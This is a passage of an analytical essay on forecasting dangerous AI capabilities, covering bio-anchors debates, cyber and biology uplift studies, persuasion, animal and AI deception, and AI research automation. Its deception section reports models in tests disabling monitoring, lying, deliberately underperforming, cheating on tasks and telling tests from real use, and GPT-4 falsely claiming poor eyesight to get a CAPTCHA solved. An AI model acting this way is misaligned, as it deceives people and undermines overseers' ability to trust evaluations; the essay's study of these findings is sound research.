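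In this calculation, the ladder is either right or wrong for all dangers at once. A separate p for each danger would be better, because someone might reasonably choose a high value for an ability that needs good robot hands and a very low one for breaking into computers.

### Warnings in a reversed order

If the order were reversed, animal-level milestones would always come too late to warn of evolutionarily new abilities, such as breaking into computers. Competence at new skills also wouldn't show that old ones were coming soon. AI would be excellent at mathematics before it had good robot hands, whether the hands were three years away or fifty, so a forecaster who saw the mathematics would know what came next but not when. Moravec's evolutionary explanation doesn't help her estimate the timing, because it implies that a method that works for mathematics need not work for the old skills.

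AI that was good at research might speed up robotics by designing better robot hands or simulators. That would be a reason to expect robots sooner, but it wouldn't depend on the order in which AI's abilities had arrived.

### Measuring AI against brains

Moravec's animal stages mostly stood for amounts of computing power, and later forecasters have made the same kind of comparison more carefully. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she defines this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles about every two and a half years.

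Cotra's main calculation starts with Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, which assumes that each synapse does the equivalent of one to ten operations when it fires, about once a second. She then allows for an AI model ten times as large as the brain, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She notes that eyes are smaller and sharper than cameras and take less energy to make. Next, she estimates how much computation it would take to train such a model, which depends heavily on whether the model has to practise tasks that last seconds or months. Finally, she uses trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods to project when a developer could afford the training.

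She called the biological quantities in these estimates "anchors". Besides the brain, they included the computation done by all the animals in evolutionary history. Her estimates of the computation needed for training spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her main result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

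Animals other than humans can serve as a check on comparisons between the size of AI models and the size of brains. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky writes that, by Cotra's estimates, a large model before 2020 was about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was a little smaller than a mouse's brain. He says we should therefore ask whether the earlier models seemed as smart as insects.

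An Open Philanthropy intern compared how well bees and a neural network sort pictures into categories. In a 2004 experiment, bees flew into a maze, saw a picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. They first learned to choose the identical picture. Then the experimenters showed them new pictures, and the correct choice was no longer identical to the first picture but belonged to the same category, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a similar test, a network that saw one example of each of five categories scored 73%.

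The intern estimated that the parts of a bee's brain that handle vision and learning do about 4 billion operations a second. At five seconds per choice, that is 20 billion operations, about a thousand times the 20 million the network needed. Putting this ratio into Cotra's model moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035, although the intern was unsure enough to suggest moving it only to 2045.

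The comparison is unfair to the bees. The five seconds was a guess, the pictures probably looked very blurred to them, and the network had trained for nothing else, while a bee's brain also has to control flight. More recent work suggests that counting brain operations also leaves out a contribution from the body. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a computer model of a bee's brain, which indicates that a bee's movements in flight help to shape what it sees and let it recognise complex patterns with very few brain cells.

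Even a fair comparison would have covered only one of a bee's abilities. The network could sort pictures, but it couldn't find flowers or get back to a hive, so it was "as smart as an insect" only on the task the intern chose.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological forecasts

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects using biological comparisons to forecast AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the figure is irrelevant, and Yudkowsky argues that AI uses computation just as differently. The computing power AI needs also falls as its developers learn more, so there is no fixed threshold to wait for. He adds that if matching an animal's computing power made it easy to match its abilities, supercomputers should be better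 at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

LeCun could have made the remark about spiders, but he takes the animal abilities that AI lacks as a sign that human-level AI is far off. Yudkowsky instead takes them as a sign that comparisons with brains predict very little, and he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

His historical evidence is less convincing. He treats Moravec as having wrongly forecast human-level AI for 2010. But in *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for it by 2010, and a personal computer by 2030.

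Six years of data now allow a better test of Cotra's method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was close on spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated how fast training methods would improve. She expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 200%. Mainly for this reason, the computing power available for training, adjusted for efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, the gap exceeds 200-fold. With the real figures, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

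The error may have had something to do with the idea of an evolutionary ladder, though it had little to do with brain size. Cotra started from the rate of progress in image recognition and assumed a slower rate, partly because transformative AI might need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. That would matter if AI needed the full range of human abilities to transform the economy, but much less if it could do so while strong in some and weak in others.

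According to Astral Codex Ten, AI has not gone through the radical change in method that Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late a forecast, and that ignorance about future methods was a reason to expect AI sooner.

If AI isn't on the animal path, Cotra's method loses its checks against bees and mice, because a network can match an animal at one task and fail at all the others. Her main calculation still holds, because it doesn't require AI to pass through a mouse stage. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on when AI will arrive. It can still do that for a broadly capable AI, but it can't predict which abilities will come first. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model might be superhuman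 at some things and have gaps elsewhere, and her method gives no separate date for a dangerous ability that arrives long before those gaps close.

### From apes to people

The reassuring argument also depends on AI progressing slowly from a cat's abilities to a person's. Some people think human evolution suggests that the last part of that progress could be very fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees', and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better design. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to produce a human, it wouldn't have taken millions of years.

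Yudkowsky finds further evidence in how much energy the brain uses. A better design should let a smaller brain do the same work on less food. Yet our ancestors' brains grew, and the human brain now takes about a fifth of the body's energy. So improvements in design must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. He concludes that great gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more hardware, and that AI might make a similar leap. He acknowledges that people landed on the moon partly because there are many of us and we can pass on what we learn, so the landing makes the advantage of a single human brain look larger than it is.

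In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to this kind of argument with what Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls the "changing selection pressures" argument. Christiano points out that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at science or technology. When our ancestors' brains changed in ways that happened to make both possible, human power grew very suddenly. But AI developers are trying to make useful systems from the start. He therefore expects a somewhat worse but already useful AI to come before a very powerful one, so that progress looks fairly smooth.

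Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that engineering will be smooth. Natural selection added a limited number of genes to an ape and produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear power stations. He takes this to show that small changes in the design of a mind can improve many abilities at once, whether evolution or engineers make them. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes a related argument. According to that argument, evolution produced brains that learn much faster than evolution does, and AI training will likewise produce something that improves much faster than training does.

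The record so far mostly favours Christiano. Astral Codex Ten counts only two sharp bends in the trends, around 2010 in the size of training runs and around 2024 in the length of tasks AI can complete. But a single ability can jump even when the overall trend is smooth. For example, Claude Fable's reliability on simple visual questions roughly doubled from one release to the next.

Christiano's reasoning also suggests that if technology appeared suddenly in our ancestors because nothing had been selecting for it, abilities that AI developers aren't aiming for could appear suddenly too. For example, a company might train a model to write software and see its coding improve steadily, while its skill at breaking into other people's software improved unevenly and nobody measured it.

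If AI capabilities don't arrive in the order in which animal cognition evolved, AI will never have a chimpanzee stage that could warn people to prepare for a leap. Yudkowsky can still cite human evolution as an example of a small change with large effects, and Christiano can still argue that progress depends on what developers select for, since that doesn't require AI to go through an ape-like stage. Christiano's argument is more useful to forecasters because they can find out what companies are training their models to do.

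### Does slow adoption make forecasts unnecessary?

In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that we don't need to predict breakthroughs in AI capabilities, because new technology spreads slowly enough to give society plenty of time to react. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and people are only now demanding laws to deal with them. He admits that we often waste the time we have.

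This is a good argument about effects that depend on wide adoption of a technology. Driverless trucks can't put most truck drivers out of work until companies have bought many of the trucks, and anyone could see that happening.

Some harms need only one user. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. By a common estimate, it disrupted about 6,000 machines, a tenth of those connected. None of the victims had to adopt anything new. An AI that could find and exploit software flaws would be dangerous in the same way, because its targets are already online. An AI that acted against its developer's wishes might do harm before it had any customers.

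Slow adoption can even make such harms worse. An attacker needs only one copy of the AI and one flaw, but a fix protects only the computers where it is installed. If hospitals and small companies take months to install updates, the attacker has months to use the flaw.

Other dangers fall in between. A group that wanted to make a biological weapon with AI's help wouldn't need anyone else to adopt the technology, but it would still need materials, equipment and people with laboratory skills. These obstacles could delay it for years, though they differ from the ones that kept steam engines in factories. Hackers also face some delays, since they have to learn new tools and may find that defenders have already used the same AI to repair the flaws.

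Narayanan recommends building a more resilient society instead of relying on prediction. For software, that would include installing updates faster, which is worth doing whether the worst attacks come next year or in ten years. But a hospital that replaces its old computers this year has less money for nurses, and it can't sensibly decide how much to spend without some idea of when the attacks will come.

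## When dangerous capabilities arrived and what they depend on

Without a ladder, a forecaster has to take each dangerous capability separately and ask what AI can already do and which abilities the harm requires. Some of those abilities are evolutionarily old and others are new:

| Dangerous capability | What it mainly requires | Evolutionary age |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Programming and logical reasoning | New |
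| Expert help with biology | Scientific knowledge and skilled hands in a laboratory | Knowledge new, hands old |
| Persuasion | Language, knowledge and some sense of what the listener thinks | Mostly new |
| Deception | Predicting how others will react, perhaps by modelling their beliefs | Disputed |
| Automating AI research | Programming, mathematics and judgment about what to try | New |
| Harm through robots | Perception, movement and handling | Old |

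### Software flaws

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on capture-the-flag challenges, which security experts use for practice. The player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), no model could finish the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was succeeding about 73% of the time.

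These challenges have no defenders, and breaking into a real company takes many more steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a more realistic test, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a large organisation to completing more than half of it. A partial attack may do no damage, but the model could still help a criminal who can complete the remaining steps.

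All the abilities this work requires are evolutionarily new. The model reads code, guesses where it will fail and runs it to check, so it gets the same quick feedback that seems to have helped AI with mathematics.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Misusing biology requires both specialist knowledge and practical skill, and AI has made much more progress on the knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%.

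AI can also pass some of this knowledge on. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same help works in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading models with some of their safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

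The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. People with AI got further through nearly all the intermediate steps, so AI probably helped somewhat. But both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to show than to describe.

The trial measured more than manual skill, because in one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer mistakes like that. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers exaggerate the practical barrier and that current models can give accurate guidance. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about this barrier is more than a year old.

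### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers subtracted the change in people who had chatted about something unrelated from the change in each of these groups.

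| Human persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, which requires only evolutionarily new abilities. Text chat also leaves out the face and voice, which a canvasser on a doorstep can use.

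Covert persuasion worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that studies like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an argument.

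That fits the absence of any visible effect on politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside studies, although every political campaign can use it. But the average effect is a poor measure of dangers that require persuading only a few people. A fraudster who contacts a million people can make a living if a hundred believe him, even though the average opinion of the million hardly changes.

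### Deception in primates and birds

Persuasion can be honest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes giving people reasons they can inspect from manipulating them by deceit. Biologists use "deception" broadly to mean misleading another individual to one's own advantage, which need not involve thought. Birds avoid the harmless hoverfly because it looks like a wasp, but the fly has no plan to fool them. The harder cases are animals that change their behaviour to suit the situation.

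In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten described a young baboon who came across an adult female digging up food and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the food. Byrne and Whiten collected hundreds of reports like this from people who studied primates in the wild. In 2004 Byrne and Nadia Corp found that species with a larger neocortex deceived one another more often.

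A single observation can't show what the baboon understood. He might have screamed once out of fear, got food as a result and learned to do it again. Experiments can partly rule out this explanation. In 2006 Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete with a person for food, which he pulled away when he saw them reach for it. The chimpanzees tended to approach from behind an opaque barrier instead of a transparent one.

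Birds that hide food have a strong reason to mislead the birds that steal it. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that scrub jays went back and moved their food when another jay had watched them hide it, but only if they had stolen food themselves. Thomas Bugnyar and Kurt Kotrschal described a raven called Hugin, who kept losing food to a dominant raven called Munin. Hugin began opening boxes he had found to be empty. When Munin came over to look, Hugin hurried back to the boxes that contained food. Eventually Munin stopped following him.

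Researchers disagree about whether any of this requires a model of other minds. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that a chimpanzee can succeed by following rules about behaviour, such as not reaching for food when a rival is facing it, without thinking of the rival as seeing or believing anything. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a computer simulation in which stress made virtual jays hide more food. It reproduced many of the results from real jays without giving the virtual birds any idea of what others knew. A year later James Thom and Clayton tested real jays and found that stress did not explain their behaviour.

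The best way to test the rule-based explanation is to remove the behaviour the animal could be reading. In 2016 Bugnyar and colleagues let ravens look through a peephole into the next room. Later, the ravens hid food while a recording of another raven played next door. When the peephole was open, they guarded their food as if another bird were watching, though they could see no bird. The apes in the goggles experiment passed a similar test.

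This is good evidence that ravens and apes keep track of what others can see. It is weaker evidence that they understand false beliefs, and many kinds of deception may require neither ability. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls and takes the food that other animals drop as they flee. When one call stops working, it tries another. It could learn to do this by trial and error. How long ago deception evolved therefore depends on the kind. Misleading others by learned rules could be very old. In the lineage leading to humans, planting a false belief on purpose may be no older than monkeys and apes, and it is possible that only humans do it.

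### Deception in AI models

Language models did well on written tests of false belief before there was much evidence that they would use such reasoning to deceive. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on questions about stories in which a character is mistaken about something. But *CogToM* showed that models do much worse on questions about what someone can perceive.

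Most evidence that models deceive strategically comes from artificial situations. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, gave six models a goal that conflicted with their developers' wishes. Five sometimes schemed, for example by disabling a monitoring system or lying about what they had done. In many of these tests, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal at all costs.

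In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a larger study. In one test, OpenAI's o3 found a document indicating that it would not be released if it did too well at chemistry, and deliberately got questions wrong. Across 26 kinds of test, o3 acted covertly 13% of the time. Training against covert behaviour reduced the rate to 0.4%, but also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

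Deliberate underperformance by models would make every other measurement of dangerous capabilities unreliable, so testers now look for it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, but found many cases of cheating, in which a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts, warned that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use.

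Models can also hide an aim when someone tells them to. The chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues hid its aim for eight weeks. It didn't change many minds, but that was more because it was unpersuasive than because people saw what it was trying to do.

As primates grow up, they can tell where another animal is looking before they can tell what it believes, and the two abilities probably evolved in the same order. Language models seem to have learned to deceive without first getting good at this kind of social perception. They learned from stories, in which a narrator usually states who left the room and who saw an object being moved. A model can then reason about who is mistaken without having to work out from a scene who saw what.

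Following a gaze would do little to help a model deceive its developers. The model needs to detect whether anyone will read its output and whether the task is a test, and it can often do both from text. This ability is a narrower equivalent of noticing who is watching, and it has improved along with models' ability to deceive, so we should not expect their poor vision to prevent deception.

The dispute about animals applies to models too. A model may cheat because it expects its overseers to believe it, or because cheating earned reward during training. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. The cause of the cheating matters for forecasting. A model that had only learned particular tricks should often fail in an unfamiliar situation, whereas one that represented its overseers' beliefs could invent new tricks. Researchers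 could adapt the peephole test by giving models an unfamiliar form of monitoring and checking whether they adjust to it at once.

### AI research

METR measures a model's ability to automate AI research partly by its time horizon. METR's original paper defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

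These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. The models did worse when METR asked for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The effect on real research is harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research was probably the main cause.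 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is roughly right, AI's poor judgment has slowed the automation of AI research but has not prevented it. Human researchers can supply the judgment while AI writes the code and chooses many of the experiments.

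### Harm through robots

When robots become able to cause harm depends on what the harm requires them to do. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, could circle over an area, detect an enemy radar and dive into it without a person choosing the target. It needed to navigate and home in on a signal, which are both evolutionarily old abilities, and it came decades before AI could write a working program. Robots still can't carry out most harms that require hands.

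Clumsiness also causes harm. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right will make 100 mistakes a day. In a hospital, one of those mistakes could kill someone. Companies shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000, so accidents may become common long before a robot could carry out a complicated attack.

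Expert opinion about robots has changed quickly. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. Three years earlier, he would have said this probably wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

### How past forecasts did

Forecasters have often been badly wrong about dangerous capabilities, in both directions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts and 22 top general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

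The same institute also surveyed 77 people about Hong's laboratory trial before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the main tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) were the most accurate, at 16%.

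So forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to answer hard questions about laboratory work, and expected it to help much more with the work itself than it did. They might have avoided both errors by considering the two abilities separately. If they had treated "AI ability in biology" as a single quantity, they would have corrected the first error by raising every estimate, which would have made the second error worse.

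Forecasts of the consequences may not follow forecasts of the capability either. When Parry and colleagues asked about a similar epidemic in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test that earlier forecasters had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups of forecasters differed, so their answers don't clearly contradict each other, but they suggest that people find it hard to predict how much a test result will change their minds.

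Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI more generally. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the million-dollar prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

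Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about tests taken on a computer or revenue. He and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the economy. His results therefore support forecasting earlier dates for abilities that a computer can check, but not for everything.

Forecasts can be accurate for most abilities but wrong about a dangerous one. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters underestimated the score by 20 percentage points.

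Forecasters can also correct a forecast too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Less than two months later METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from harder tasks.

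### Forecasting without a ladder

Forecasters don't need animal stages if they measure the dangerous capability directly. The test should resemble the harm as closely as is safe, because good scores on written biology questions did not predict what novices could do in a laboratory. It should include the tools and helpers that a real user would have, and testers should check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Results also go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year.

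The next step is to extrapolate, using a trend from the same domain. Suppose we want to know when public models will complete software tasks that take an expert a full working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours, this takes

log₂(167 / 27) = 2.6 doublings.

At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over nine months, until around September 2027. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, it would take until about mid-2028.

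Even within a domain, equal proportional increases in task length are not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Extrapolating from one domain to another is riskier still. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A forecaster would have no evidence for applying a 3.6-month doubling time to robot hands.

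Most harms need several abilities, and a single missing one can prevent them. The forecaster should therefore list the abilities, find the one that will be available last, and ask whether a person or a tool could supply it sooner. In symbols, if a harm needs abilities 1 to n,

earliest date of harm = max over i of min(AIᵢ, Personᵢ, Toolᵢ)

where AIᵢ is the date when AI can supply ability i, and the other two are the dates when a willing person or a suitable tool can. The minimum picks the first available supplier of each ability, and the maximum picks the ability that comes last. This gives the earliest possible date, since someone also has to want to do the harm and avoid getting caught.

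An AI can supply much of the specialist knowledge needed by a person with no laboratory training who wants to misuse biology and works alone. Their weakest ability is laboratory skill, which the AI lacks and the novice hasn't learned. In Hong's trial, about one in twenty people who had AI's help completed the main tasks in eight weeks, and the laboratory supplied their equipment and materials. In this case a weak physical ability does delay the harm, and better AI answers to written questions would not shorten the delay much. New laboratory trials are therefore more useful to forecasters than written tests.

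Automated laboratory equipment might shorten the time a novice needs to do laboratory work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, though people designed the experiments and operated the bench. If such equipment becomes cheap and needs less help, a novice's lack of skill will matter less. Forecasters must also estimate when that will happen and who will be able to buy the equipment.

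If a trained laboratory worker joins the novice, they have the missing ability without any improvement in AI. Chan and colleagues likewise distinguish lone actors, who remain limited by practical skill, from organised groups, which can pool their skills. The group still needs controlled materials, and getting them becomes its main obstacle, so safeguards on those materials could reduce the risk substantially. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and companies that make DNA had to check customers and orders.

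An AI may also find the accomplice itself. In a test that OpenAI described in March 2023, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The version in the test couldn't see pictures, so, with some help from the researchers, it asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 used language and deception to make up for its lack of vision, which is one of the oldest animal abilities.

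Getting someone to help with a serious crime is much harder than hiring someone to solve a puzzle, and each additional person might go to the police. But a helper may not know what the work is for, and an AI that can contact many thousands of people needs only one to agree. For any harm that requires a physical ability AI lacks, a forecaster should estimate both when an AI could cause it alone and when it could do so with human help, which will usually be earlier.
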